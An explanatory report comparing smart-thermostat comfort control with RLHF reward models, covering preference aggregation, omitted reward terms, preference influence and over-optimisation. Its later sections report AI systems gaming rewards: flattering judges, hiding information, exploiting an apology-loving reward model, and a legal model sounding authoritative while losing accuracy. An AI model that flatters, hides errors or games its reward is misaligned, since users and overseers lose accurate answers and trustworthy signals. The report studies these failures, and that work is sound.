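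People can also exaggerate their votes and overrides if they know that a system is learning from them. They may even be uncomfortable at the temperature they request, as the Indiana household was at 18 °C. Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues (2026) warn in *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes*, a review of 541 studies, that when inferred preferences don't match what residents feel, automation may do the wrong thing in ways that are hard to correct.

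The most practical approach is probably to let overrides guide the controller from day to day and to survey a few people at random times as a check. Pathak and colleagues included random surveys to learn about the hours when nobody had touched the thermostat. In a system like the one in Ottawa, a few survey questions a week could show whether people in the cooler zone liked the temperature or had stopped trying to change it.

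## How far do these lessons apply to AI systems trained on human preferences?

Chatbot developers usually collect judgements more directly than the thermostat systems did. They show someone two answers to the same question and ask which is better. From many such choices they fit a reward model, a neural network that gives every answer a score. The fitting uses the Boltzmann formula from the thermostat examples, with two options and $\beta = 1$:

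$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

Here $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ are the scores, so the more often people choose an answer, the higher it scores. In the second stage, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and RL makes high-scoring answers more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes a penalty for drifting too far from the chatbot's starting point. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

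In the second stage, the score stands in for people, much as PMV stands in for occupants. *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* is the closest equivalent in buildings. It fitted a model to each person's votes and then trained a controller on the model's output.

Four theoretical papers on *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, discuss difficulties similar to those of comfort indices. Their arguments don't rely on evidence from buildings, so the parallels with PMV are this report's interpretation.

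### Whose preferences win when people disagree

A reward model normally receives the question and the answer but not the identity of the judge. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information *hidden context*. They prove that when hidden context affects people's choices, the standard method ranks options by their *Borda count*, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it beats each of the others. (The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen at random and a model flexible enough to produce any set of scores.)

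If the three office workers whose ideal temperatures were 21, 22 and 26 °C compared four settings in pairs, each would prefer the setting closer to their ideal.

| Setting | Wins against 22 °C | Against 26 °C | Against 27 °C | Against 28 °C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 °C | | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 26 °C | 33% | | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| 27 °C | 33% | 0% | | 100% | 44% |
| 28 °C | 33% | 0% | 0% | | 11% |

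A reward model fitted to these choices would give 26 °C the highest score, although Ana and Ben both prefer 22 °C. If 22 and 26 °C were the only options, 22 °C would win. Adding two settings that are nobody's favourite changes the result, because 26 °C wins every comparison with them. Developers can therefore affect whose preferences win by choosing which answers to show people. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that RLHF inherits from Borda voting.

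The opposite problem is a majority with weak preferences outvoting a minority with strong ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority gains a little, and some poorer students never learn how they could afford college. Pairwise choices don't record how much each person cares, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from these choices alone.

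If disagreement is random noise that affects every answer in the same way, the method's ranking matches the one based on average benefit. But *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern and Micha, 2026) points out that treating conflicting preferences as noise around one true answer ignores the possibility that people hold different values.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores, which is wide where judges would disagree. They tested it on data in which some judges had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, with no labels showing which standard each judge had used. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its range cut this to 20% or 13%, depending on the version,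 and accuracy on helpfulness fell by about two percentage points. The tests did not cover chatbots trained with these reward models.

Other researchers fit separate reward models, as Kim and colleagues did for comfort. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) found that models for different groups of judges matched each group better. It describes the work as preliminary, and it tested only predictions of preferences, not the answers a chatbot would write. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow an individual's stated criteria. Its scores predicted how well a reward model works when used to select answers or train the model that writes them, and did so better than the scores of earlier benchmarks.

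Personal comfort models often looked accurate until someone compared them with a constant guess, and personal reward models need a similar check. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) predicts each user's choices with three sets of weights: one fitted to that user, one fitted to all users, and one fitted to a random other user. It defines the gain from personalising as the improvement over the other user's weights. The improvement over the weights fitted to all users is a stricter test, since a developer who didn't personalise would use those.

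Some published work connects this research with thermal comfort. Adachi, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus*, include thermal comfort among ten test problems for a group decision-making method. They use the same pairwise formula as reward models but keep a separate estimate for each person. Whoever runs the process chooses a number $\rho$ between 0 and 1. The worst-off person gets a weight of 1, the next $\rho$, the next $\rho^2$, and so on, so everyone counts equally when $\rho = 1$, and the worst-off person gets nearly all the weight when $\rho$ is close to 0.

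If discomfort is the distance from a person's ideal temperature, this rule gives the three office workers 22 °C when $\rho$ is above about 0.62 and 23.5 °C when it is below. The trade-off is at least visible, but a small change in $\rho$ can shift the thermostat setting by 1.5 °C.

### What the reward leaves out

None of PMV's six inputs measures how stale the air is. Suppose a controller's reward depends only on PMV and energy savings, and the controller can close the dampers that let in fresh air. On a cold day, closing them can increase the reward, because heating outdoor air takes energy.

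In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when an omission like this is harmful. In their model, a person cares about several things and always wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. A robot's reward covers only some of the things the person cares about.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they reward only the first two. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. If none of them can fall below zero, one possible course of events is:

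| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the optimisation helps, because the site had neglected revenue and engagement. Then it takes too much from the other two.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the final result can be arbitrarily bad, whichever attributes the designers include, if two conditions hold. First, moving far enough from the present state in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. In the table, the floor at zero prevents a disaster, and the final total is only slightly below the starting total.

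These conditions fit buildings poorly. People don't want ever more warmth, and once PMV reaches zero the comfort term cannot improve further. The energy term still rewards using less energy, so the controller would close the dampers if no rule required a minimum supply of fresh air. That rule is a simple case of one remedy in the paper, which is to forbid the robot from changing what the reward omits. The remedy is much harder to apply when nobody has a complete list of what the reward omits.

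The other remedy is to keep updating the reward so that it covers whatever matters most at the time. This is guaranteed to help only if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and leaves them able to change the reward. A building manager who reviews the setpoints each season is in roughly that position.

More recent theory suggests that even small errors in a reward function can matter. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that should pass through an intermediate step to reach a valuable goal, and then has to wait a long time before trying again. If the reward function gives the intermediate step a twentieth of the goal's value, the system gets the most reward by staying at that step forever and never reaching the goal.

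*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that for any margin of error in specifying a reward, however small, some reward within that margin is catastrophic. The proof doesn't show that a developer is likely to end up with such a reward. The paper describes the one it constructs as unnatural, and says that most natural ones should be fine if the error is small.

### When the system can change what people want

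People in a cold office may come to feel neutral there, and their votes will then support the setpoint that changed how they feel. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematics of RL to the general problem, in which a person's reward function can change and the AI's actions can change it.

Suppose raising an office from 25 to 27 °C in summer saves energy worth one point a day. The staff lose three points of comfort a day for ten working days and then adapt completely. The controller is 20 points behind after ten days and breaks even after 30, so it raises the temperature if it plans for the whole summer but not if it plans only a day ahead.

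Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two possible reward functions and a permanent change from one to the other. A system that adds up rewards as people experience them will cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the person's average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it. Planning less far ahead doesn't fully solve the problem, because some influence increases reward immediately, as when clickbait gets a click now but damages trust later.

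They compare eight ways of deciding which version of the person should count. Four of them would work like this in the office:

| Whose judgement counts | What the controller does | General weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The staff's on each day | Raises the temperature if the summer is long enough | Rewards changing people |
| The staff's at the start | Stays at 25 °C | Can lock in old preferences |
| The staff's at the end | Raises the temperature and ignores the ten bad days | Gives influence free rein |
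| Both, with neither worse off than if the controller did nothing | Stays at 25 °C | May permit almost nothing |

None of the eight works well in every example. Some systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots, are meant to influence their users, so a ban on all influence would be too strict.

Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF is closest to rewarding a system by people's judgement at the end, because judges compare finished answers. A chatbot can then earn reward by flattering the judge, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Retraining the reward model may not correct this, because people whose preferences have changed will report the new ones.

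*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that satisfying expressed preferences can't be the whole aim, because a system that shapes what people want can look as successful as one that respects their choices. The office evidence makes this plausible, but it comes from slow adaptation to temperature, which is a weak guide to how a chatbot could affect someone's political views.

### Are preferences the right target?

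Fanger treated neutrality as the goal, but about half the time people wanted to feel something else. Asking them what they prefer would fix that mistake. However, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are also the wrong target for many AI systems.

One of their arguments is that people build preferences out of values and reasons, which a single score leaves out. Another is that some values are hard to compare, so a person may have no settled preference for a score to represent. Preferences can also adapt to bad circumstances. An elderly man who has spent years unable to afford heating may say that 15 °C suits him. A controller that matches his preference will keep his home at 15 °C, even though a good carer would worry about his health.

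Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, which the people affected negotiate and agree on. They accept reward functions for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another. Heating an office is close to such a task, so it should be one of the easier places to use a reward function, but engineers spent decades aiming for a sensation that people often didn't want.

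A defender of preferences can reply that the system should aim for what the man would want if he knew the risks of a cold home. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that informed preferences help when people are mistaken about facts, but doubt that they help when someone's values themselves change, because the later preferences aren't necessarily better informed than the earlier ones.

A second reply is that somebody still has to choose the standards. People disagree about what a good assistant does, which again raises the problem of combining their views. Halpern and Micha keep people's preferences as the input and look for fair principles for combining them. Agreeing on a standard isn't enough either. ASHRAE's comfort standard sets a target for a particular kind of service, but engineers still needed a formula to predict whether a building would meet it, and most surveyed offices fall short.

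*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that the preferences people reveal through their choices are not enough for alignment, since they can be misinformed, harmful or adapted to circumstances. This criticism seems stronger to me for general assistants than for narrow systems, where it seems only partly right because a person's choice is often good evidence of what would help them.

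### Where the comparison breaks down

The controller in *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* chooses a fan mode for each of seven zones every five minutes. If each fan has four modes, there are 16,384 possible combinations. A chatbot that writes 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{470}$ possible answers, most of them nonsense. Its reward model could therefore misjudge far more answers without anyone noticing, and there are far more ways for training to exploit those errors.

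Reward design is difficult even when a system has few possible actions. *PIRS* cites Togashi's survey of heating and cooling rewards, in which most formulas were specific to one problem and rarely transferred to other climates or building types.

Occupants also notice many errors quickly, whereas a reader may not know that a confident medical answer is wrong. But people can feel a problem without identifying its cause, as John Wentworth argues in *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, an essay that uses air conditioners to make a point about AI. Single-hose portable air conditioners blow hot air out of the window, which draws warm outdoor air into the house through gaps elsewhere. Buyers feel the cool air from the machine and, Wentworth claims, don't blame it for the warm air. The air conditioner in the essay had an average rating of 4.7 stars out of 5.

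Many readers disagreed in the replies to *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*. One estimated that a single hose reduces efficiency by about 25 to 30%, and an owner of the same model wrote that it had cooled their home by about 10 °C in a heat wave. But another owner of a one-hose air conditioner had been disappointed without knowing why, and none of the reviews they had read mentioned the problem.

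Wentworth then announced a test in *Preregistration* that would compare one air conditioner with and without a second hose. The second hose helped much less than either Wentworth or the main critic had predicted. However, *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* concludes that the chosen metric mostly failed to measure what it was meant to. The episode therefore supports the claim that cooling is hard to measure more strongly than the claim that buyers are easily fooled.

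The most important difference is probably how a system can affect the people who judge it. A building controller can change someone's vote only through the room or by ignoring complaints until they stop, whereas a chatbot talks to the person who rates it. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) describes research in which RLHF made a model's mistakes harder to spot, so its ratings rose while its actual performance fell. Dragan, who worked on safety at Google DeepMind, expected the greatest risks from models that can competently pursue a flawed goal in situations unlike their training.

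No building controller described so far comes close to that, and several earned less reward than a simple schedule. The history of comfort control therefore provides plenty of evidence about bad measurement, but very little about what happens when a powerful optimiser works on a slightly wrong score.

### What stronger optimisation does

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how a useful score can turn harmful. A chatbot gives one of three answers, whose true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Before training, it gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a misleading feature.

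Suppose only the third answer has that feature, with a score of 1. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Among the two common answers the reward picks the better one, so it looks reliable. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model, training makes the probability of each answer proportional to its original probability times $e^{r/\lambda}$:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Chance of the third answer | Average reward | Average true quality |
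|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

With a weaker penalty, the reward keeps rising, but quality peaks and then collapses. A developer who stopped at 0.1 would conclude that the reward model worked.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found this pattern in experiments on scaling laws for reward models, using a stronger "gold" reward model to stand in for true human preference. The gap between the gold model's score and that of the reward model being optimised grew predictably with the amount of optimisation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last.

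The misleading feature can be as ordinary as an apology. In a case from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, and the chatbot then learned to exploit this in training. The paper proposes continually updating the reward model with information from inside the chatbot as it changes, so that loopholes don't stay open.

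*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a more dramatic failure in a model trained on legal questions. The table shows three early checkpoints. The reward comes from the training questions at that step, and the other two figures come from 84 separate test questions:

| Training step | Reward | Accuracy | Score for sounding like a lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50% | 0.890 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44% | 0.916 |
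| 45 | −0.088 | 33% | 0.937 |

After the full 476 steps, accuracy on a separate set of 320 questions was 43 percentage points lower than before training. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers were 86 words longer on average, with more citations and more legal jargon. The paper's subtitle calls the behaviour "strategic abstention", so some of the lost accuracy may come from answers that don't commit to a conclusion.

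*Better Call Reward* presents this as over-optimisation, but much of it may be due to a poor measure, like a thermostat with its sensor in the wrong room. In the pattern Gao and colleagues describe, the reward is a good guide at first. Here, the correlation between the reward and the correct result stayed around zero during training, and accuracy was already falling between the first two checkpoints.

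Optimising a flawed reward doesn't always lower true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple case of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer. This reward still ranks the answers correctly, so optimising it does no harm. The essay also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in which true quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the errors in the reward.

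Errors in ranking the best answers do the most damage. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) shows mathematically that a reward that ranks the best 10% of answers correctly can work nearly as well as a perfect one, even if it misjudges all the others. But a reward that reverses the order of the best answers steers training towards the wrong ones.

By this standard, PMV's tendency to exaggerate how hot or cold people feel far from neutral is fairly harmless, because a room rarely reaches those conditions if the controller can keep it near neutral. Putting neutral 2.4 °C too high, as PMV did in San Francisco, is much worse. *Chasing the Tail* improves its rewards by repeatedly comparing the highest-scoring answers with each other. A building manager could do something similar by surveying people at the temperatures the controller sets.
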